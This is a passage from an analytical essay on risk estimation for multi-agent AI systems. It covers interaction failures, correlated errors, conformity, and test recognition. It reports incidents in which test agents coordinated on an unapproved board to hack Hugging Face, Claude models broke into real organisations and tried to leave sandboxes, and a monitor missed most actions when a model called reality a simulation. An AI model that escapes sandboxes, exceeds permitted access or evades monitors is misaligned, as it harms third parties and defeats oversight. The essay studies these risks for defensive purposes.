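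Ma and colleagues start from that question. For each of thirteen interaction risks, they name a rule that the organisation must preserve. They simulated five of the risks as small office workflows and ran each workflow with ten models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. They analysed 1,158 runs, 1,020 of them from the main experiments.

| What should hold | Failure | Runs with the failure |
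| --- | --- | --- |
| Total compensation to a customer stays under a cap | Payments by several agents together exceed it | 47 of 60 (78.3%) |
| Evidence counts for more than rank | Reviewers wrongly blame a supplier because a powerful vice-president does | 24 of 120 (20.0%) |
| A decision keeps its status across handovers | The customer's email misstates whether a discount was approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 (25.3%) |
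| Delegation respects the requester's permissions | Restricted information reaches the requester | 70 of 90 (77.8%) |
| Work goes to the reviewer who has the evidence | The contract goes to someone else | 149 of 240 (62.1%) |

When an intern made the same false claim about the supplier, reviewers repeated it in only 1.7% of runs. The false blame occurred with six of the ten models, and the other four failures occurred with all ten. No model was the safest on all five, so a company can't avoid these failures just by choosing a better model vendor. The percentages are not estimates of how often these failures happen in real offices, because Ma and colleagues designed each workflow so that the failure could occur, and the compensation test included a customer who was trying to exploit the agents.

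The results also qualify the claim that these failures exist only in interaction, because an agent's part in a failure is often visible when the agent is tested alone. In the compensation test, the agents could look up what the customer had already received, but they did so less often under stronger performance pressure. In the delegation test, the specialist agent could ask what the requester was allowed to see, but it did not ask in any of the 90 runs. A test of one agent could have caught both omissions, but only if the tester already knew that a shared cap or another person's permissions were at stake, which the agent's own task would not have revealed.

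### The Hugging Face incident and the flash crash

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* (2026) of the agents' behaviour. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was apparently to find out how the test was scored.

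The agents were designed to have no channel between them, but the board connected them during the test and made them a multi-agent system. An analysis that took the system's boundary from the design would therefore have examined the wrong system.

An assessment of one agent could have shown whether it was able to break into computers, and whether it would leave its permitted area if doing so seemed likely to help it understand its score. To the extent that the agents shared a model, assessors could have learned a lot about the rest from testing one. An engineer could also have tested the isolation as a component and looked for ways around it, without a theory of how agents interact. Neither approach would have revealed how many agents would join, how they would share their findings, or what an agent does after it reads messages from hundreds of others that are already attacking. Single-agent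 assessments are still useful, but the incident is good evidence that they are incomplete.

Financial markets offer an older precedent with much simpler programs. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of the two market regulators, a large trader's program was selling futures contracts at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. People have since disputed how much of the fall the first program caused, but the loop needed no malfunction, and nobody could have seen it by testing that program alone.

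### Adding interactions to the fault tree

A defender of fault trees can reply that the analyst only has to add such interactions to the tree. Once the insurer knows that two agents together can exceed the cap, it can add that event and a control to prevent that, such as a shared record of payments.

Ma and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They used AI agents to diagnose each of their five failures and change the workflow, for example by passing the requester's permissions along with a delegated request. They then ran each repaired workflow 20 times, and the targeted failure occurred in 3 of the 100 runs, all in the discount workflow. Known interaction failures therefore seem fixable, although these retests used a single implementation, so the repairs may work less well with other models.

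Finding all the failures is harder. When the auditing agent examined the repaired runs, it reported 30 further problems that the repairs had not targeted. On closer review, 14 were related interaction risks, 14 were operational failures and 2 were leads without sufficient proof. An analyst who had added only the five known failures to a fault tree would have missed the others.

The analyst can't list every interaction in advance either. Five agents form 10 pairs and, counting larger combinations too, 26 groups of two or more. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs and 32,752 such groups. These totals exaggerate the work because most groups never share anything that matters, and a list of failures like MAST helps the analyst decide where to look. But such lists are new and still differ a good deal. Cemri and colleagues have 14 entries, Huang and colleagues 15, Ma and colleagues 13, and Shekkizhar and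 colleagues 20.

A fault tree is thus still a good record of the interactions that people have found. But its total covers only those interactions, even if all its rates are right, so the insurer should treat that total as a minimum.

### The comparison with human organisations

Companies have always relied on people who misunderstand one another, withhold information and put their department's targets first. If job descriptions, audits and approval rules keep these problems roughly under control, the same kinds of measures may be enough for AI agents.

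Reid and colleagues concede much of this. Their 2025 report says that failures between agents often mirror those of human teams but can be more prevalent. In 2026 they write that organisations can extend familiar practices, such as the separation of duties, to agents and need not reinvent them. The repairs by Ma and colleagues also resemble practices familiar to any accounts department, such as keeping a shared ledger for a spending cap or requiring staff to check who is asking before they release a file.

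The 2026 report also names four differences between agents and employees. One is speed, which can leave reviewers with more cases than they can read and too little time to step in. The flash crash is an example of this problem, which is older than language models. Companies already know how to build the automatic controls that speed requires, such as a limit on payments per minute.

Many agents can also be copies of one specification, so a single flaw appears in all of them at once. Employees trained from the same manual may share its mistakes too, but because their experience differs, one of them may notice the mistakes.

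Agents also have transient identities. An agent may exist for only one task, and neither dismissal nor liability deters it. The company that runs the agent remains after the task ends, and Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for every agent. This is straightforward for the insurer's own five agents but harder once the repairers' agents join, because the insurer may not know who runs them.

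Messages between agents can drift into a form that people can't follow. Reid and colleagues suggest in their 2025 report that this could happen if agents that communicate only with one another adapt their language to save bandwidth or gain influence. An audit trail would then contain every message, but a supervisor could not tell what they meant. Fixed forms for handovers leave less room for such drift.

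There is little evidence on whether agents perform worse than people in the same position. Ma and colleagues compared models only with one another, so their figure of 78.3% for breaking the compensation cap has no baseline from human staff under the same pressure. Many office procedures work because a clerk who receives an odd request will phone a colleague to ask whether it is right. The experiments suggest that agents lack this habit. The specialist agents in the delegation test never asked about the requester's permissions, and the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied never went back to a source to check what another agent had told them. An insurer that hands its existing procedures over to agents would have to make such checks compulsory.

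## Agents that fail together

The fault tree treats the three checkers' misses as independent, so it understates the insurer's risk if they tend to miss the same claims. If all three misread the same kind of forged invoice, for example, the second and third checkers add no protection on those claims. If the three always missed the same claims, the insurer would pay 500 bad claims a year, as many as with a single checker, instead of the 1.25 expected if their misses were independent.

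In engineering, redundancy means having several parts do the same job so that one can cover for another. It protects only against failures that the parts don't share. Testing the checkers one at a time can't show how much protection the insurer has, because each would miss 5% whether or not their misses overlap.

### Why agents miss the same claims

Agents in a monoculture share the blind spots of their common model. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of five fraud-detection agents adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model consistently misreads, all five agents pass the fraudulent transactions, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem, since they often have similar designs, training methods and training data.

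A shared input or tool can mislead several agents even if their models have nothing in common. The fault tree already includes one example, an intake summary that omits the date of the damage. Ma and colleagues list a related risk, which they did not simulate, in which several reports from one source seem to confirm one another.

The checkers may also reach their models through the same service. For *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) reached 29 of the 38 models they studied through a single provider, OpenRouter. An insurer that relied on one provider for all three checkers could lose them all in one outage. If it still counted a missing response as approval, it would pay every bad claim that arrived during the outage.

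Agents can also fail together because they influence one another. Conformity bias is an agent's tendency to change its answer to match what others have said. Unlike monoculture, it requires contact between the agents.

These causes need different remedies. Replacing a model doesn't restore a missing date, and hiding the checkers' answers from one another doesn't remove a blind spot they share. Some shared failures would remain even without these causes, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite an experiment in which the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program. People had written the versions independently to the same specification, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

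### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers describe shared failures with a single number, β, which is the share of each part's failures that strike all the parts at once. If a part fails with probability p, it fails together with the others with probability βp and separately with probability (1 − β)p. The probability that three parts all fail is then about

((1 − β)p)³ + βp

The cubed term is the chance that all three checkers fail independently on the same claim, and βp is the chance that a shared cause makes them all fail. With a 5% miss rate and β = 0.2, each checker misses 4% of bad claims independently and 1% through the shared cause. All three therefore miss (0.04)³ + 0.01, or about 1.006%, of the 10,000 bad claims. The insurer makes about 101 bad payments a year, compared with 1.25 if the checkers failed independently. Using three checkers instead of one cuts bad payments by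 a factor of about 5, rather than the 400 expected under independence.

| β | Payments from the shared cause | Payments from separate misses | Total a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 1.21 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.64 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.16 | 250 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Even a β of 0.01 makes the total five times what it would be if the agents failed independently. At the higher values, the total is almost proportional to β, so if the insurer's β is off by 50%, its estimate of bad payments will be off by about 50% too.

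In this model, adding more checkers of the same kind barely helps. At β = 0.2, a fourth would lower the total from 100.6 to 100.03, and no number of them would bring it below 100. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the same limit for AI auditors that share components with the system they audit. If the insurer instead added a checker that misses half of all bad claims but shares no cause of failure with the others, the total would fall to about 50.

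### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against about 13% at random. Agreement was somewhat higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

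These percentages can't serve as β because they cover only questions that both models got wrong, and β depends on how often both are wrong. Also, a claims checker can miss a bad claim only by passing it, so two checkers that miss the same claim always "agree".

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether models make errors on the same items. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, were given 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

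Kohli also used a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With the measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. Human annotators scored 5.79 on the same measure, but the comparison is biased towards people, because any mistake most annotators shared would have counted as the correct answer.

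Ghanem and Al-Bander convert Kohli's "roughly two votes" into a β of about 0.46, assuming that each judge errs 10% of the time. They call this figure indicative and treat the rate of shared failure behind it as an upper bound. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of diverse design.

Kohli's counts support that caution. At the judges' actual error rate of about 32%, the same conversion gives a β of 0.49, which predicts that all nine judges would err together on about 158 items. They did so on 51, which allows a β of at most 0.16. Evidently many errors affected several judges but not all nine, a pattern that a single β cannot represent. For the insurer, a β of 0.16 would mean about 81 bad payments a year, and a β of 0.49 about 245. This threefold range comes from a single dataset of sentence pairs, not insurance claims.

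*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) puts a beta factor into a model of a whole system. Three AI models read the official hazard codes of nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times each, and a program combined their answers by majority vote. The models failed 0, 7 and 30 times in about 90 attempts each, and the vote failed once. If the two weaker models had failed independently, they would have failed together about three times on average, but they never did. With only nine chemicals, this is weak evidence. The team chose its values for the shared fraction and left estimating them from fresh test cases to future work, so none of these studies can supply a β for the insurer.

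### Giving way to the group

In the standard experiment on conformity, by the psychologist Solomon Asch (1951), participants went along with a unanimous group's obviously wrong answer in about 32% of the critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses this rate as the human baseline for a test in which a language model answers after seeing seven earlier participants choose the same wrong option.

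*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a design that separates errors caused by peer pressure from errors caused by not knowing the answer. Each model answers alone, then answers again after being told that several peers agree on a different answer. Models that gave up a correct answer mostly switched to the one the group had named rather than to other options. This weakens redundancy, because the agents end up making the same error.

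Ma and colleagues tested the effect of pressure from a superior in a follow-up to their experiment with the vice-president who blamed a supplier. Reviewers privately reached a wrong conclusion in 13 of 24 runs when the person making the claim had power over them, and in 7 of 24 when the person had no power over them. An impressive job title without power did not increase errors. The samples are small, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and pressure from a boss may work differently from pressure from equals.

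A rate of giving way can have the same effect as a β, although it isn't one either. Suppose the insurer's checkers have no blind spots in common, but they answer in turn and each sees the earlier answers. If, for illustration, Asch's 32% is the chance that a checker drops a correct objection once everyone before it has approved, the second and third checkers each miss 5% of such claims on their own and give way on 32% of the other 95%, for a total miss rate of 35.4%. Of the 500 bad claims that pass the first checker, 500 × 0.354 × 0.354, or about 63, pass all three, even though tests of each checker alone would still show a 5% miss rate.

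The insurer can prevent this by having each checker record its answer before it sees the others. In many systems, agents that ignore wrong peers may also ignore right ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measures both effects and finds that remedies that make agents more resistant to wrong peers also make them less receptive to right ones. The insurer loses little from this, since one objection already stops a payment and no checker has to persuade the other two.

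### The reply from reliability engineering

Engineers can fairly answthat a fault tree can account for shared causes. The NASA manual's example of three redundant components already includes one, and the insurer only has to add one more event to its tree. Researchers have also begun to apply the method to AI. Besides the beta-factor studies, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models repeated calls to one language model in a similar way. In its model, there is some probability that all the calls return a copy of one result, and otherwise each call succeeds or fails independently.

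The insurer could get the missing data by planting 2,000 known bad claims among the real ones. About 20 of them would get past all three checkers if β is 0.2, and about 1 if β is 0.01. The insurer has to plant claims because nobody notices the real ones that all three checkers miss.

The reply is right about the method, because even a rough β is better than leaving out the shared cause, which amounts to assuming that β is zero. But the insurer can't look up β once and keep using it, as it might with a valve's failure rate.

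One reason is that β depends on the task. Kohli's results were fairly stable, with nine judges worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent ones across four datasets and several wordings of the question, but all four datasets involved judging short texts. The insurer's checkers might share few of their misses on inflated repair bills and nearly all of their misses on a new kind of forgery. A β averaged over last year's claims would hide that difference.

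Communication between the checkers also changes β. If the insurer measures β while the checkers work separately and later gives them a shared notebook, the old value no longer describes the system, even though no model has changed.

Model updates are harder to control, because a vendor can replace the model behind a product name. Tunctürk and colleagues accessed two of their three models through names that did not specify a dated version. An update can improve every checker and still make the system worse, because more accurate models tend to agree more in error. For example, if new versions lowered the miss rate from 5% to 3% but raised β from 0.2 to 0.5, bad payments would rise from 101 to about 150 a year. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment whenever a model version, a prompt or the mix of cases changes, which would make the planted claims a recurring expense rather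 than a one-time study.

### Mixing model families

Running each checker on a model from a different company probably helps against monoculture, but it doesn't make the checkers independent. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and were still equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Tieman and Markou looked for a better way to predict which models make the same mistakes than checking which company made them. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. The smaller the saving, after a correction for the mix of characters, the more different they considered the models. They then compared the models' errors on ten separate benchmarks. Their score for shared wrong answers, in which zero means no more agreement than chance, was 0.167 for the most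 similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore halve the overlap, but the study only observed pairs and did not test whether teams chosen this way make fewer mistakes.

Mixed panels have also failed to clearly beat their best member. On one dataset, Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best judge on 71.8%. On two others, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Tunctürk and colleagues found that the three models' combined vote did not clearly beat the best single model.

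Both studies used majority votes, in which weak judges can outvote a strong one. The insurer pays only if nobody objects, so an extra checker that works separately can't cause another bad payment. Kohli's numbers look better under this kind of rule, because all nine judges were wrong on only 5% of the items, while the best judge alone was wrong on 28%. But the rule also causes more false alarms. At least one judge erred on 710 of the 1,000 items, and an insurer that acted on every objection from such a panel would delay payment to many honest claimants.

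A different kind of check may help more than another model. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors by how much they share with the system they audit, and their top grade requires fixed rules for the most important checks. They also don't count a model as independent if its vendor doesn't disclose what it is. The insurer could have an ordinary program compare the date of the damage with the policy record. That program would have none of a language model's blind spots, but it would check only what someone wrote it to check.

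The program must also take the date from the claimant's original form. If it reads the intake agent's summary, it will miss the same information the three checkers missed. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking the same source again from consulting an independent one, and varies the model and the source separately in its tests. An insurer that buys models from three companies but gives them all the same summary varies the model but not the source.

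## Estimating likelihood when agents adapt

All of the insurer's estimates of bad payments, whether or not they include a shared cause, assume that next year's rates will match last year's. That may be the weakest assumption in the calculation once there are agents on both sides of a claim.

To estimate a likelihood, an analyst needs a defined event, a reference class (a group of similar past cases to count) and conditions that persist for as long as the estimate is in use. Defining the event includes deciding what counts as one trial. Suppose the three checkers together pass 1% of bad submissions, which is about the rate expected if a fifth of their misses have a shared cause. A repairer's agent rewords a bad claim after each refusal, and each new wording has an independent 1% chance of passing. Within 69 attempts, the claim has about an even chance of being paid (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), and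 an agent that learns from the refusals would need fewer. The 1% rate per submission is still correct, but the insurer loses money per claim, so it should measure how often bad claims are eventually paid and limit resubmissions.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose the insurer tests its payment agent on 3,000 claims and the agent never pays the wrong account. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The insurer looks for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

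(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. If it were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

A rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 wrong payments in a million claims. This is an upper limit, and the agent may never fail, but the test can't rule out that many errors. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the insurer would need about three million trials without a failure.

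The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the insurer wrote only 100 different claims and made 30 copies of each with new names and amounts, the agent may treat all 30 copies of a claim alike. The insurer has then run closer to 100 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 3%. The bound also stops applying when conditions change, for example if the vendor updates the model the day after the test.

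### Six runs in 141,006

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the AI company Anthropic searched the records of its hacking tests for similar events. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so there were three incidents. The models were told that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment so that they did. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

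Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later corrected the count in an alignment assessment of the incidents. The first search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold even though the number of known break-ins rose, because the wider search changed the reference class.

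Neither figure is an estimate of how often deployed agents will break into other people's systems. That rate is how often an agent meets conditions like those in the tests, multiplied by how often it then does harm. Anthropic has a rough measurement of the second factor. It built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and in 82% of 150 runs Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious program. But the program running the exercise was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic says it does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment. The 82% implies harm in about 1 run in 120 if they arise in one run in 100, but in less than one run in a million if they arise in one run in a million.

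The count does show that these failures can happen in practice and that the company's own first search missed some. Anthropic had so far reached two of the three organisations in the original report, and neither had noticed the break-ins before being told. A low number of complaints from victims would therefore be poor evidence that an agent is safe.

### How the conditions change

A model update can suddenly change a measured rate. Anthropic tested several of its models on the hacking exercise and on a set of ordinary coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in.

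| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank the models exactly. Even so, an analyst who measured Mythos 5 and assumed its successor would behave much the same would have been far off. Newer models are not always safer. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, attempts to leave the sandbox became less common, but harmful actions in the hacking exercise became more common.

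An agent's context can change its behaviour just as much, even if the model stays the same. The context is everything the model is given when it acts, including its instructions, its memory of earlier work and the results of its last actions. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, and the model acted against the company's website in about 69% of the replays. When Anthropic inserted a notice from the website forbidding access, this fell to about 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. A firmer note from the person giving the task reduced it to zero. A record showing that the website belonged to a long-established business made almost no difference. The insurer's checkers could also change their behaviour if they keep notes on past claims, because their context in December would differ from the one the insurer tested in January.

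Other agents may also adapt to the insurer's agents without intending to cheat. Suppose the insurer's agent usually offers 10% less than the repairer asks. Repairers' agents that record these offers will learn to ask for 11% more to get their normal price. Nearly every estimate is then inflated, but the insurer's records of how often repairers inflate their bills come from before the agents learned to do this.

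Attackers respond to controls. In the event tree, the insurer held large payments for two days, and staff caught 60% of the bad claims they held. If fraudsters find out where the limit is, they will keep their claims below it. Staff would still catch 60% of the bad claims they held, but they would hold very few. The insurer might see so few bad claims among the held payments that it concludes fraud has fallen.

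Agents can also get around a control without studying it first. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a filter that blocks dangerous actions, the model often tried a similar action and got blocked again. A separate monitor that could read the model's reasoning, which described the real internet as a simulation, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. There is no evidence that the model wrote its reasoning to mislead the monitor, but the detection rate depended heavily on that reasoning, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another.

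The insurer can slow some of these changes by insisting on a fixed version of the model and clearing the agents' memory between claims. It cannot control the repairers' agents or fraudsters in this way. In *The New Frontier*, an article on insuring AI, Schneider and Szpruch argue that insurance based on past data does not suit systems that change their behaviour in real time. They want a review after every modification and continuous monitoring in between. They still expect insurers to build on their experience with cyberattacks, where opponents also adapt. Even so, each estimate needs a date after which it is no longer used.

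### When a model recognises a test

An estimate based on tests also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, calls this a "silent assumption" of safety testing. The assumption fails if a model can detect signs of a test and change its behaviour in response.

Models can often tell whether they are being tested or deployed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found a distinction between the two situations in all of them. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor.

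It is less clear how much this ability affects behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. There is also evidence of an effect. A passage from an Anthropic report, quoted in a forum thread started by Igor Ivanov, describes researchers damping a model's internal signal for "this is a test", after which misbehaviour rose moderately. Some testers take the problem seriously enough to hold back their results. Anthropic did not publish the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was in a test, according to company documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). *A Calibrated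 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for this reason.

Suppose, as a bad case, that an agent recognises 80% of its 3,000 test claims as tests and never fails on those. Only the other 600 claims are then informative about real use, so the rule of three's ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 5,000 failures in a million claims.

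An analyst can't correct for this with a safety margin alone, because recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in every run where it took a severely harmful action. The exercise was in fact a simulation, so the model might have held back if it had believed the targets were real. Anthropic concedes that it can't tell whether this explains the harmful actions. But Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated during the real incident, so a model that calls its situation fake wouldn't necessarily behave well if it believed the situation was real.

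The insurer can test more easily than the testers of general-purpose models, because it can plant claims through the usual channel, where a checker has few clues that a claim is a test. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model would attack a hospital can't give it a real opportunity.

### Putting numbers on AI-enabled cyberattacks

When counting isn't possible, analysts can ask experts for probabilities. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies whether language models can stand in for the experts, names AI-enabled hacking as one of the most developed areas of AI risk modelling. The most detailed example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation SaferAI and outside specialists. It covers nine kinds of attack.

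In one of the nine, organised groups attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly harm without AI. They split the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' known tactics, and gave each step a probability of success, given that the steps before it had worked. Getting into the network had a 60% chance, for example, and running malicious code there 50%. Multiplying all the steps gave a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. With 10 groups, 200 attempts per group each year and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the result is:

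10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Next they asked how these inputs would change if the attackers had AI that could solve certain benchmark tasks. They used a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their estimates and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. This took so much work that the team used human experts for only the ransomware attack, one of nine they studied. For the other eight, the team used a language model that answered as five invented experts, and they also used the model on the ransomware attack for comparison. Finally, a program drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the yearly harm for each draw.

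With the simulated experts, the ransomware model gave these results for yearly harm:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves even the hardest tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The upper end of the first range is about 200 times the lower end, and this understates the disagreement. The human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The ranges also describe uncertainty about the average year, so a single bad year could fall outside them.

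Murray and colleagues' model mostly leaves out adaptation, including defenders' responses to AI-assisted attacks. They expect to have to keep revising or replacing their models as criminals, defenders and police react to one another. They mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both lock and steal its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them. A model built around locked files and missing backups would not describe such an attack well. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

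*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the added harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview and considers which conditions of release would keep that harm below a legal benchmark of $1 billion. If the range of estimates were as wide as the one for ransomware, it would include values above and below the benchmark, and the conditions needed would depend on which value the regulator chose.

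### Loss of control and the case for rough numbers

Carlucci and colleagues accept this kind of modelling for cyberattacks but argue that it fails for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably constrain or stop AI systems. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI co-wrote both papers, so the dispute is more a question of where the method applies than a disagreement between two camps.

They give three reasons. First, cyberattacks have an agreed list of steps, but nobody has an established way to break loss of control into steps that an analyst could quantify. Second, there are decades of records of cyberattacks, but a catastrophic loss of control has never happened. Third, the inputs would have to come from tests of what models are inclined to do, and those tests are still immature. The event is also poorly defined. Carlucci and colleagues point out that some researchers use "loss of control" to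 mean a permanent loss of human oversight, while others use it to mean a temporary departure from intended behaviour.

The lack of a precedent can't be used to set a reassuringly low upper bound on an event's probability. The rule of three calculates such a bound from the number of trials without an event, but nobody has settled whether a trial here would be a conversation, a deployed model or a year of use. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which argues for quantifying AI risks, acknowledges that loss of control is unprecedented but says the American nuclear regulator also uses expert estimates successfully. Nuclear experts, however, can at least base their judgement on failure records for pumps and valves.

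Assumptions are easier to spot in rough numbers than in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". On its own, that phrase could mean one chance in 100 or one in a million, and hardly any later event could prove it wrong. Because Murray and colleagues used numbers, they could see that one of their experts had given a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently by overlooking that figure. They also noticed that AI seemed to reduce the harm in two of the nine scenarios. They traced this partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools would get in a skilled attacker's way, and partly to an artefact that arose because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which pulled down the average. Nobody would have found the artefact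 if the report had called the risk "slightly lower" instead of giving numbers.

This benefit depends on experts agreeing about what they are estimating. Two people who disagree about the chance of breaking into a small company's network can look at the same records, but if they disagree about which steps lead to a loss of control, comparing their numbers won't settle much. The errors also multiply. If an analyst proposes six steps and can estimate the probability of each only to within a factor of three, the product could be up to 729 (3⁶) times too high or too low, and a reader who sees only the middle value wouldn't know.

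The insurer should put numbers on its risks and state which model version, type of claims and dates they apply to. For cyber misuse, the ranges help identify disagreements and compare priorities, but they are too wide to show that a model is safe to release. For loss of control, an analyst can report measured rates for particular situations, such as the 82% in Anthropic's exercise, without multiplying them into a probability of catastrophe. Officials who must act without that probability can use planning methods that don't require it.

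## Scenario planning and what a few scenarios leave out

Scenario planning is one such method. It lets planners test a policy against several possible futures without estimating how likely each one is. The British government has published five AI scenarios, set in 2030, as a shared baseline for its departments. The main doubt for the insurer is whether a few scenarios can cover enough of what many agents might do to one another.

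### Origins at RAND and Shell

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote brief stories about how nuclear weapons might come to be used. strategy+business, a management magazine, dates them to the late 1940s, and WikiEducator's *A brief history* dates them to the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell later made the method famous in business. Its planners sent senior executives their first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, about two years before the first oil crisis. Harvard Business Review (2013) describes how Pierre Wack, who had run planning at Shell's French company, joined the planners to win the executives' attention. Wack, a former magazine editor, concentrated on telling plausible stories about the world Shell would have to do business in.

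*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) says that forecasts served companies reasonably well in the fairly stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s their errors became more frequent and sometimes dramatic. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) repeats Wack's main complaint that forecasts tend to be wrong when a company needs them most. A forecast usually extends an established pattern, and a company most needs a warning when that pattern is about to break.

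### How planners build a set of scenarios

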